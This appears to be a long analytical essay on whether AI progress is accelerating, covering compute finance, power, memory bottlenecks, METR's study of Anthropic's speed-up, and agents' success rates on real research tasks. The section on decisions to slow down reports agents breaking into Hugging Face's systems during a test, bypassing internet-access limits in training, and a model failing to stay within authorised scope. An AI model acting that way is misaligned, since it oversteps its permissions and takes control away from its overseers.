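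Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The deals support that for the next year or two, but they are weaker evidence about later years because lenders are counting on future revenue, and Broadcom and Google guarantee the payments of a customer whose orders they profit from. A fall in AI revenue would hurt the borrower and its guarantors together. Anthropic's growth was already much slower in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second.

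Analysts expect spending growth to slow sharply. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $416 billion in 2025, $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then almost no growth through 2030. If that proved right, and chip performance per dollar kept improving at its present pace, the computing power bought each year would double only every 1.7 years. But these forecasts have been far too low before. According to The Next Web, the consensus for 2026 AI capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

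### Power and construction

American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. One gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US power generation, which Epoch AI calls a "large but manageable" share. It would be about half of France's generation and 90% of Britain's, so most other countries would find it hard to host development on this scale.

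Electricity use grows more slowly than compute because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Since 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power capacity every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Those rates imply that computing per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year from late 2027 with the same gain in efficiency, AI's share of American power would rise from 5% to about 20% by mid-2030, unless the country generated more. The larger share would be much harder to manage, so power looks like a stronger limit around 2030 than it does today.

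Epoch AI estimates that data centers take an average of 2.1 years from breaking ground to reach a gigawatt of capacity, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years across the sites it had tracked. The dates are approximate because Epoch AI infers them from permits and satellite images, which can lag behind construction.

A fixed building time forces companies to commit early, though it doesn't cap growth. To sustain growth of 2.5-fold a year with a two-year delay, they must start building about six times as much new capacity as they are now opening. They can do little for two years if demand exceeds their plans, and they will have unused buildings to pay for if it falls short.

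SpaceXAI has shown that faster building is possible. It projected that Colossus 2 would take 12 months. The site had no working capacity when it first appeared in Epoch AI's records in February 2025. By April 2026 it had 560,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.9 gigawatts at the ratio of power to computing that Epoch AI gives for Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The project seems to have run a little late but was still much quicker than average.

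Companies can also build many sites at once. Anthropic's programme uses five, each with a developer that already had land and a power connection. Construction time therefore limits total capacity less than it limits the size of the largest site.

### Memory and the capacity to serve agents

Running a model for users depends on memory as well as arithmetic. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which depends mostly on arithmetic speed. It then produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters and stored data about the conversation so far. This second stage depends mainly on how fast the memory can deliver data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from May that memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the cost of AI chip components. At that share, a 50% rise in memory prices would raise the total component cost by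 about a third.

Demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while two rough measures of demand, Google's token count and an estimate for all providers, have grown about tenfold. The paper calculates how many output tokens Nvidia's latest chips could have generated at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model.

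| Tokens in the request | Output tokens in the answer | World output per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimates potential demand at current prices at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. For short requests, supply would have been five times even the top of that range. That margin would disappear in about 18 months if demand grew tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. For the long requests typical of coding agents, demand could already have exceeded supply. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI doesn't know the size of the models people use.

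A chip shortage limits how many tokens can be produced, so prices rise or people switch to smaller models. Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% so far in 2026. Token counts can't keep growing tenfold a year if hardware capacity grows only 3.4-fold, unless each token takes less computation.

Software can reduce that work. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Kimi K2.6 also compresses the data it stores about a conversation, which requires more arithmetic but lets the chips fetch much less from memory. These are one-off gains, so developers have to keep finding new ones to sustain a growth rate.

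Newer hardware helps too. In November Epoch AI reported that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity measured in 8-bit arithmetic. These rates imply doubling times of 5.5 and 8.7 months. The agent estimate uses a new index that, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed, so much of the extra growth probably comes from chips better suited to running agents.

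A single year is too short to establish a trend, and the advantage should shrink once memory is no longer the main bottleneck. In its May analysis, Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold, and expected the slower of the two to determine the long-run growth rate. Even 4.6-fold growth is less than half the growth factor of token demand.

### Decisions to slow down

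Trend lines don't account for developers choosing to slow down, as some did in 2026. During a security test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

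OpenAI paused training again in September, this time more widely, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, according to Press Trust of India (September 2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

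A single two-week pause delays a trend by at most two weeks and does not change its slope. Repeated pauses would reduce the slope. If developers stopped for two weeks in every 13 and made no progress during those weeks, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 4.3 months.

A shelved release affects the data differently, because METR plots time horizons by release date. A model held for three months awaiting approval appears three months late, even though its abilities already exist inside the company. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that delay is most of a doubling. Public trend lines could therefore show a slowdown while progress inside laboratories continued at the old rate. The effect also depends on rivals, because another company can set the next record during the delay.

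## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

The best public AI scores have risen at a fairly steady pace since 2024, faster than before. Progress inside Anthropic seems to have sped up again. METR reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version of the report, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

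### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Steady exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so in forecasting, progress counts as speeding up only if the doubling time falls. It can fall once, say from seven months to four, and then stay constant. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes a time D and each later one is shorter by a fraction q. Then *n* doublings take

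D + D(1 − q) + D(1 − q)² + … + D(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = (D/q)[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ].

The bracket approaches 1 as *n* grows, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is D/q. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 10% shorter, the total is 40 months.

| Doublings completed | Time since the start | Total growth | Length of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 months | 32-fold | 2.6 months |
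| 10 | 26 months | 1,024-fold | 1.5 months |
| 20 | 35 months | 1 million-fold | 16 days |
| 50 | 39.8 months | 10¹⁵-fold | 17 hours |

No real process can complete this series. Developers need weeks or months to train a model and about two years to build a large data centre, and they have limited chips, power and money. At some point before month 40, the doublings must stop getting shorter. The end date also changes greatly with q, moving to month 80 if q is 5% and to month 20 if q is 20%. q is hard to estimate because it depends on small differences in length between one doubling and the next.

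An AI agent's time horizon could rise rapidly towards infinity without the agent becoming infinitely capable. An agent with a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task has a 50% chance of finishing a 13.5-hour task. If the chance of a mistake falls to 1% an hour, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-hour task. As the chance of a mistake approaches zero, the horizon grows without limit, even though the agent has only gone from failing sometimes to hardly ever failing. Todd gives a related reason why many people expect METR's horizons to grow superexponentially: the planning and error-correction skills needed for tasks of several weeks should also work for tasks of several months.

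### Similar pasts, different futures

Growth curves that later diverge widely can look almost the same in a short data series. Suppose a time horizon grows 64-fold in two years. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| Shape of the trend | Doubling time during the two years | Growth in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 4 months throughout | 8-fold |
| One change of slope after a year | 4.7 months, then 3.5 | 11-fold |
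| Superexponential, each doubling 10% shorter | 5.1 months at first, 3.0 by the end | 46-fold |

Halfway through the two years, the steady and superexponential curves differ by a factor of 1.4. The curve with one change of slope stays within 12% of the superexponential one. METR's confidence interval for a single model often runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, so a few horizons would not be enough to tell these curves apart reliably. Yet by the end of the next year, the highest forecast is almost six times the lowest.

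METR's shorter doubling times for recent models are evidence that growth sped up at some point, but they don't show whether it is still speeding up. Knowing the cause of the speed-up would help more in judging that. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. A developer that devotes 1% of its compute to reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and still have most of its compute for other uses. Once the share is 50%, the amount can only double before further growth requires more total compute. The latest reported doubling time for METR's horizons is still only 3.6 months, so the expected slowdown has not clearly begun.

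### Testing for a change of slope

To test for a breakpoint, analysts compare a single straight line with two lines that meet at a chosen date. The two lines always fit at least as well, because giving them the same slope produces the single line again. An analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the best one will find some improvement even if the data contain only random variation around a single line. A fair test has to allow for both the extra slope and the search for the best date.

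To compare possible growth curves, Epoch AI hid some of the data in April 2026, fitted each curve to the rest and checked which best predicted the hidden points. The curves included a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of its four measures of AI capability, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others. Other upward-bending curves also predicted well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular date or shape.

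Epoch AI found that the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That analysis used data up to December 2025 and put the later rate at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. The September 2026 estimate is similar, at 14 points a year.

Reasoning models may not explain the whole change. In Epoch AI's scores, the top score for a model without reasoning training rose from 126.2 points (GPT-4, March 2023) to 135.8 (a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025), or about 5 points a year. GPT-4o scored only 128.8 in May 2024, so 7 of the 9.6 points came in the last nine months, a rate of more than 9 a year. GPT-4o's score is uncertain by several points, so this is only a hint that progress in models without reasoning training sped up too.

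Since then, the trend in the public record has looked linear, with a gain of about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. A single change of slope in 2024 fits this better than continuing acceleration.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores don't cover unreleased models. METR's investigation at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, is the most detailed outside look so far. Mowshowitz quotes METR's report of 5 November at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's staff had access to benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and surveys of employees. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

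METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this judgement on all the evidence it saw, most of which remains secret.

The main public evidence is narrower and comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes benchmarks that aren't public. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained points on that index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously reported a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express'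 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR called them Models 2, 3 and 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

The newer models make a one-time jump a less likely explanation. Anthropic estimates that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models in April 2026. If progress had then returned to its old pace, later models would have lowered the fitted slope, but adding Models 2, 3 and 4 raised it.

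They also make the result less sensitive to the choice of breakpoint, which had been a serious problem in April. Anthropic's figures then implied that growth had sped up 1.9-fold if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3-fold if it came at Claude Opus 4.6, less than three months later. The second estimate depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR, for its own analysis, tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models. Almost every version gave a rate about twice the old one.

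The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scores support a smaller speed-up. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run and that larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he puts progress at about 1.4 times the old rate. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check that evidence. Ord's figure is within METR's range of plausible values, so the disagreement is more about the best estimate than about whether progress sped up.

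### What Anthropic removed, and what it has said since

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the redactions to a report of about 100 pages removed most of the evidence it found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but he accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

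METR has some independence from the companies it studies. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them.

Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR, which also saw a private version, judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's analysis of Anthropic's private numbers gave a factor of 1.97, but that estimate is far too uncertain to distinguish from two.

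McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety rules. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in its stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold in those rules. The company based this on its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and said it is still evaluating the implications.

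### Was Anthropic only catching up?

A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that already work elsewhere. METR found that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

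People had the same argument about Mythos Preview in April. Ramez Naam converted its score to Epoch AI's scale and concluded that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead, without any acceleration in the field as a whole. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cites Naam's graph as evidence that Mythos was not far off the general trend. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether the comparison was meaningful. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* accepts the comparison but notes that Claude models had always done relatively badly on the index. If a company's models stop underperforming, its own trend has changed, which matters for predicting its next model.

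The public ECI scores given earlier allow a rough check.

| Models compared | Period | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | June 2024 to November 2025 | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2025 to September 2026 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | August 2025 to September 2026 | 16 | 15 |

Anthropic sped up only 1.3-fold by this calculation. Ending the second row in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 points, would give 23 points a year and a speed-up of 1.7. Scores for single models are too uncertain for a firm estimate, and this comparison leaves out the unreleased models that raised METR's figure. Still, it suggests that some of the gap between METR's result and the public record comes from the choice of index and models. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks,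 while progress in mathematics has more influence on the high end of Epoch AI's index.

Anthropic's earlier progress doesn't seem to have been unusually slow, at least by industry standards. In the first row, its public models gained about 14 points a year from mid-2024 to late 2025, the same as the whole frontier. METR lists slow earlier progress as a reason its estimate may be too high, since a low baseline would make ordinary progress afterwards look like a speed-up. If the normal rate were 20% above the one METR used, for example, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

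Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, also used public data to test whether catching up could explain the result. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's finding but ended up convinced by it.

### A faster company and a straight frontier

Anthropic could double its pace without changing the trend in record scores for some time. Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and a company 6 points behind it speeds up from 14 points a year to 27. The company gains 13 points a year on the frontier, so it needs five and a half months to catch up. Until then, another company holds every record, and the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year.

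After that, the public frontier should get steeper, unless the company holds back its best models for longer and longer.

The two trends can't remain compatible indefinitely. If Anthropic gained 27 points a year from Fable 5.1's score of 164, it would reach 191 in September 2027, while a frontier that gained 14 points a year from GPT-6 Astra's score would reach only 180. That 11-point gap would be well outside the usual uncertainty for one model. These figures assume that a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch AI's, which may not be right. Even so, the next year of public data should be much more informative than the last.

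A doubled pace is not yet visible in time horizons either. If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 27 points a year would double horizons every 2.2 months, much faster than the 3.6 months last reported for METR's horizons.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more compute every year before October 2025, so compute would have had to grow faster to raise the rate of progress, and METR found that it had not. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but METR doesn't think any of these can explain why it lasted.

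Its best estimate, which it describes as very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2. Over METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3, the same share would put AI's contribution between 0.2 and 1.6 times the old pace.

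AI probably accounted for a much smaller share of the speed-up at the start. Anthropic interviewed the people behind Mythos Preview's gains and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI. METR also thinks that other causes contributed a lot to the speed-up of late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. For the faster pace to continue, AI's help must have increased as the earlier causes faded. That is plausible because Claude became able to write code unaided for hours at about the time the speed-up began, but several other things changed at Anthropic in the same period.

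The effect of AI is also hard to separate from the effect of spending. A laboratory that gives each researcher ten agents instead of one gets more help from AI, but it also pays for ten times as much inference. Even if the agents cause the speed-up, some of it would disappear if the budget stopped growing.

#### Code and self-reports

Staff at Anthropic gave much higher estimates of AI's effect. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents gave them little thought, and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

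A 12-fold rise in productivity could be compatible with only a doubled pace of progress, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. If doubling labour alone raises research output by 41%, a 12-fold rise in effective labour raises output only 3.5-fold. If doubling labour raises output by 21%, the same 12-fold rise doubles it.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a clearer definition for claims about AI productivity gains. Under this definition, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would find its AI as valuable as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI. A gain that large from the company's models is very unlikely, according to the article.

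Code output can be counted without relying on anyone's impressions, but the counts also need interpretation. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but warned that this overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves. He assumes that each line of code is as useful as before and that the code is no more verbose. Under those assumptions, he says, all the standard economic models he tried show more than a doubling. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

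In a simple model where coding accounts for a share *s* of what makes research productive, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8ˢ. A share of one third doubles output, and a share of one fifth multiplies it by 1.5. If half of the eightfold total is padding, useful code increases only fourfold, and a one-third share multiplies output by 1.6. These figures describe individual researchers, and the company as a whole would speed up less if its experiments had to wait for chips.

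#### Tasks that computers can check

METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks, where training works best, so its index could overstate the improvement in other work. Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests that need a clear pass or fail tend to use tidy tasks rather than the messy ones common in real jobs. The same tests can also miss progress. METR notes that improvement in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even while AI has been helping to solve famous open problems.

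This limitation matters less for AI research than for most other work. Much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, which is close to what the index covers. But choosing which experiments to run is much harder to score. Researchers told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them rather than by doing its own research, though they saw early signs that this was changing.

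### When would the feedback sustain itself?

AI can speed up AI research without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Each improvement makes AI a better research tool but also uses up the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. METR's *Notes* describe a July 2026 paper by economists on whether the benefit from better research tools can be strong enough to keep acceleration going by itself.

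The condition is easiest to see by comparing one doubling of AI capability with the next. Suppose the second takes *h* times as much research as the first. Better AI makes the laboratory *m* times as productive, and its other inputs, such as staff and chips, raise output *x*-fold. Then

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × h / (m × x).

If *m* times *x* is greater than *h*, the doublings get shorter. The process sustains itself only if *m* alone is greater than *h*, so that the doublings would keep getting shorter even if the laboratory stopped adding people and chips. The table assumes that each doubling takes twice as much research as the last.

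| Gain from better AI (*m*) | Gain from other inputs (*x*) | Next doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 33% longer |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 11% shorter |
| 2.5 | 1 | 20% shorter |

In the second row, progress is accelerating, but only because the laboratory keeps spending more. If its budget stopped growing, the laboratory would be in the first row. In the third row, the acceleration is self-sustaining for as long as the numbers hold. With a first doubling of four months and no other inputs growing, the 40-month series described earlier would require *m* to be only 11% higher than *h*.

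METR's evidence from Anthropic does not show that AI's contribution has passed this point. A pace 1.9 times the old one, mostly thanks to AI, means AI helped a great deal while staff, chips and spending were also growing. It doesn't measure how much harder the next improvements will be to find. A single faster slope since October 2025 is also not superexponential growth, in which the slope would keep rising.

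METR thinks the speed-up itself could be increasing. The published estimates have risen from at least 1.5 in September's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's report. But these are averages over different sets of models, and the intervals around them are wide, so they are weak evidence of a rising pace. METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

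## Do the doublings show up in real work?

AI's progress on benchmarks shows up in real work, but at a much lower level and probably at a slower rate. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By comparison, the best recent models can reportedly complete tasks on METR's test suite that take a person a working week. Programmers write much more code with AI, but the number of finished products has grown far less.

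### What test tasks leave out

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's self-contained, automatically scored tasks are a poor guide to ordinary work, and he quotes METR's own list of the differences. Automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take and leaves little need for judgement. No task involves cooperating or competing with anyone. Few involve a scarce resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few.

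It is also harder to say where a task begins and ends in a workplace. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that goals can change partway through a project and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. A test of speeding up a slow web page would supply the page and a target loading time, but an employee given the same job may need to find out which users are complaining, persuade another team to change its database, and satisfy a manager who had something else in mind.

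Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field can be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose work METR times. A task that METR rates at ten hours could then take an experienced employee one hour, so an agent that completes it would save that employee one hour.

METR rated its longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as a changing environment or mistakes that can't be undone. No task had more than half of these features, and each additional one cut success by roughly 8%. But models improved about as quickly on the messier tasks in this sample as on the tidier ones.

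Agents also do worse when people judge their work instead of automatic tests. In 2025 METR gave 18 tasks from open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of attempts, but none of the work that METR reviewed was ready to use, often because it lacked adequate documentation or test coverage. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agents' solutions that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human programmers normally do.

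A stricter standard can shorten a time horizon by much more than it lowers the success rate. If reviewers reject half of the solutions that pass the tests, a model that passes 80% of the time produces acceptable work only 40% of the time. To produce acceptable work half the time, it would have to pass the tests on every attempt. Its 50% horizon for acceptable work would therefore shrink to the length of tasks it almost never fails.

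### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published the most detailed data on how well agents perform in real work, covering requests its researchers made while doing their jobs. In September, OpenAI explained that it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and all of those had failed, a published success rate of 46% would correspond to a true rate of 37%.

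In the September data, which ran from January to July, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. In its November update, OpenAI gave success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

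Naam notes that the November update used a revised method as well as a longer series, so its values shouldn't be joined to September's.

Success depended at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. The table below combines figures from OpenAI with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific jobs, so the rows may overlap.

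| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

The lowest rate is for writing code, even though benchmarks show some of AI's fastest gains in coding. Code for a large system already in use has to fit with everything around it, unlike code for most self-contained test problems. Monitoring a training run is a narrower job, with a clearer right answer.

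Google published a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon in September. Naam reads it as showing 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes. The chart covers a single period, so it doesn't show a rate of growth.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam uses these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that OpenAI's agents have an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This is higher than OpenAI's own numbers imply, because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He then compares the company data with horizons predicted from scores on a capability index. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons based on company data.

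Those predictions are not measurements. The longest 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. With that horizon, the gaps would be 15-fold and 27-fold. These figures are probably too low, because Mythos Preview is older than the models in the company data and comes from another developer.

Differences in human speed could account for much of the rest. If METR's times are ten times as long as an expert would need, correcting for that would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold and the 41-fold gap to about fourfold. The correction is valid only if the company data use the times of people who already know the work. Ten is the top of the range, so the true correction is probably smaller.

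An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose one request in ten is impossible for anyone. An agent must then succeed on 89% of the possible requests to succeed on 80% of them all. If success falls as slowly with task length as OpenAI's October figures imply, this alone makes the 80% horizon almost three times shorter. Naam's adjustment is therefore reasonable, but his result depends on how many failures he attributes to the requests and the tools.

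OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. The calculation below places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and fits them with the type of success curve METR uses.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

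The 80% value for October happens to match Naam's, although his calculation adjusts the data and this one does not. It is the weakest part of the table, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any used to draw it. Rounding in the published percentages could by itself put the October value between 12 and 21 minutes. The change since March could be anything from a small fall to more than a doubling.

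The estimate for the 50% horizon is more certain. Allowing for rounding, it doubled every four to six months. If METR's benchmark horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it grew almost fourfold between March and October, while the horizon implied by OpenAI's data grew 2.6-fold, so the ratio between them rose by about half. This supports Naam's claim that real work is falling further behind the benchmark, but the difference is much smaller at 50% success than at 80%.

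The two time horizons are still far apart at 50% success. If METR's working week means 40 hours at that success rate, the benchmark horizon is about 18 times the one from OpenAI's data.

#### Is 80% the right standard?

An agent can save a lot of time even if it succeeds on fewer than 80% of tasks. Suppose a three-hour task takes ten minutes to hand over to an agent and 20 minutes to check, and the researcher does the whole task from scratch if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, the researcher spends an average of 2.8 hours per task and saves 6%. At 46%, the average is 2.1 hours and the saving is 29%. Doubling the success rate makes the saving almost five times as large.

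The result depends heavily on how long checking takes. If it took an hour instead of 20 minutes, the researcher would lose time at a 23% success rate and save only 7% at 46%. Agents are most useful where mistakes are easy to spot, which may be one reason researchers use them so much for monitoring and troubleshooting.

OpenAI's researchers do seem to find coding agents valuable. The company asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In another poll, described in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer combined with a model from 2024. The respondents work for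 the company that makes the product and were answering hypothetical questions, so their answers deserve less weight than the success rates. Still, the answers suggest that agents are useful for more than 16-minute jobs.

### Harder requests or easier ones?

A workplace success rate can hide progress, because researchers may give an agent harder or less clearly defined tasks once it handles simple ones reliably. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. METR's test suite avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, at least until METR changes the suite.

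Suppose agents succeed on 50% of well-defined three-hour tasks and 10% of vague ones, and a fifth of requests are vague. The published overall success rate is then 42%. A better model raises the rates to 70% and 30%, and researchers respond by making three fifths of their requests vague. The overall rate rises only four percentage points, to 46%, even though the agents have improved by 20 points on both kinds of task.

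Grouping tasks by how long they take a human, as OpenAI does, removes only part of this effect. It stops a shift towards longer tasks from lowering the rate within each group, but it doesn't account for this year's three-hour tasks being vaguer than last year's.

The mix of requests can also change in the other direction, as people learn what agents are good at and stop asking for things that usually fail. According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that changes in what staff delegate may have affected its success rates, and Infobae reports that the company thinks part of the improvement may come from this. OpenAI's September data give some reason to take the warning seriously. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs, which have the two highest success rates in the table above, were among the kinds of work that grew notably between January and August.

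The available data don't show which effect is larger, so it isn't safe to assume that the true rate of progress at OpenAI is faster than the published one. Changing requests don't explain the low success rate either. If researchers avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to fail, success across all research tasks would be even lower than 46%. High-level planning, for example, still made up a minimal share of agents' output in August.

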